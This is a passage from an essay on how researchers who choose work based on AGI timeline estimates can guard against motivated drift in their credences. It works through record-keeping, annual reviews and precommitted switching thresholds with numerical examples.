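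Several commenters object to the inputs instead. One thinks newcomers forget how quickly the field is growing and overestimate how long they need to train, since some people have contributed within their first year. Another warns that if everyone took a doctorate first, the field would produce less research in the meantime. The same commenter suggests comparing policies, such as preparing for an early date until 2027 and then reconsidering, because nobody has to follow one plan until 2042. This seems the best improvement. It is also timely, because the earliest of the three dates is only months away and anyone who chose a plan for it should be deciding what to do next.

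The most serious objection is that a plan affects what the person following it learns. Someone who assumes that AGI will come in 2042 has no use for evidence about earlier dates, so she may choose work that provides none and then find little reason to change the plan when she reviews it. The researcher's work on government plans, for instance, would teach her a lot about ministries but almost nothing about whether small experiments predict what works at scale, the question that mattered most to her credence.

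### How credence drifts towards the work

Concentrating on one scenario may also change what a person believes. The researcher will spend two years reading about an intelligence explosion, talking to people who expect one and answering sceptics. She will best remember the arguments she has used most often. She also has a motive to keep her estimate high, because she would have to tell her funder if it fell to 5 per cent.

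The post on timelines warns against altering credences to justify a preferred plan. One commenter describes someone who would have eight times as much impact if AGI came late but thinks it seven times as likely to come early. She would do best to plan for late AGI, but the commenter expects her to suffer cognitive dissonance from working for years on the assumption she considers less likely. The easiest way to end the discomfort would be to decide that AGI will come late after all. Credences can drift in either direction, and someone working on the reliability of present AI systems has the same motive to decide that an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

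Fleisher's distinction between endorsement and belief helps somewhat here. He argues that requiring authors to believe what they publish would make motivated reasoning worse, because people who need to publish would have a reason to form the belief. A researcher has less need to deceive herself if her job depends on her plans being useful rather than on an explosion being likely. But keeping the two attitudes separate for two years is harder than defining them, and how well AI researchers manage it is unknown.

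A field can also come to overestimate the probability of the scenario it studies without anyone's credence changing. Suppose equal numbers of qualified people give an intelligence explosion a 5, 20 and 50 per cent chance, an average of 25, and only those above 30 per cent think it is worth working on. The specialists will then all be people at 50 per cent. If a funder divides its money in proportion to the specialists' average credence, the explosion will get twice the share it should. The specialists may know things that the others don't, so the funder shouldn't ignore them, but it also needs to ask some of the people who looked at the subject and chose other work.

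### Records, reviews and conditions for switching

The simplest precaution is to record the credence separately from the reasons for doing the work. On one page the researcher writes her 36 per cent, the date, her definition of an explosion and the period the estimate covers. On another she writes how useful her plans would be if an explosion came and who else is writing similar ones. If she later finds herself more committed to the project, she can check whether her credence or her reasons have changed.

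She can also use the record to measure drift. If her credence has risen from 36 to 50 per cent after a year, she has reacted as if she had seen evidence about 1.8 times as likely if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise, which is more than the 1.3 she allowed for all the evidence of 2026. If she can't say what that evidence was, she should go back to 36. This check will miss some drift, because an intelligent person can nearly always find a respectable reason for what she already wants to believe. A colleague who works on something else and writes down an estimate before seeing hers would be a better check.

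Review dates stop her from putting the question off. A quiet year should lower her credence slightly, from 36 to about 34 per cent if she had spread it evenly over ten years, so a figure that never moves is suspicious too. She also shouldn't review too often, because every new model brings a week of excitement or disappointment, and she will struggle to finish anything if she reconsiders her career each time. Once a year is probably enough, with an extra review if a major result bears on a point her estimate depends on. Between reviews, she should spend some time on evidence that her own project doesn't produce, so that the next review is worth having.

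Conditions for switching are harder to set, because she has to work them out before she knows which answer she will want. Halfway through her two years, the reliability work would be worth 10 units in the time left, or 7.5 if changing subjects wastes three months. If the plans gain value steadily, finishing them is worth 50 units multiplied by her credence, so she should switch only if her credence has fallen below 15 per cent. Before she started, the threshold was 20 per cent. If half-finished plans are useless to a government, all 100 units come from the second year and the threshold falls to 7.5 per cent. Some reluctance to abandon a project is therefore rational. Fleisher builds a similar inertia into his account of endorsement, but he does it by raising the value of whatever a person has already endorsed. It is safer to calculate the value lost by switching, because a general preference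 for one's own project could justify continuing for ever.

She can then write down what evidence would take her credence from 36 per cent to below the 15 per cent line. It would have to be about three times as probable without an explosion as with one. Convincing proof that a shortage of computing power stops automated research would be enough. News that another team had published similar plans would have deterred her at the start, but it would not be enough to make her switch now. Her second year would still be worth 9 units, compared with 7.5 for switching.

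A company may stop publishing the figure that such a condition mentions or start calculating it differently, or something may happen that she never thought of. She should be free to revise a condition, but in writing, and before she knows whether the old one has been met.

The researchers in a field shouldn't all adopt the same condition for leaving. If everyone working on the explosion had promised to leave when the credence fell below 15 per cent, one experiment could make them all leave within a month, as the experiment at noon did to Kitcher's chemists. With equal stakes and logarithmic returns, a fall in credence from 36 to 14 per cent is a reason for 22 of the 36 people on the scenario to leave. The 14 who stay should be those with the most nearly finished work and the least to offer elsewhere, and somebody has to ask them to stay.
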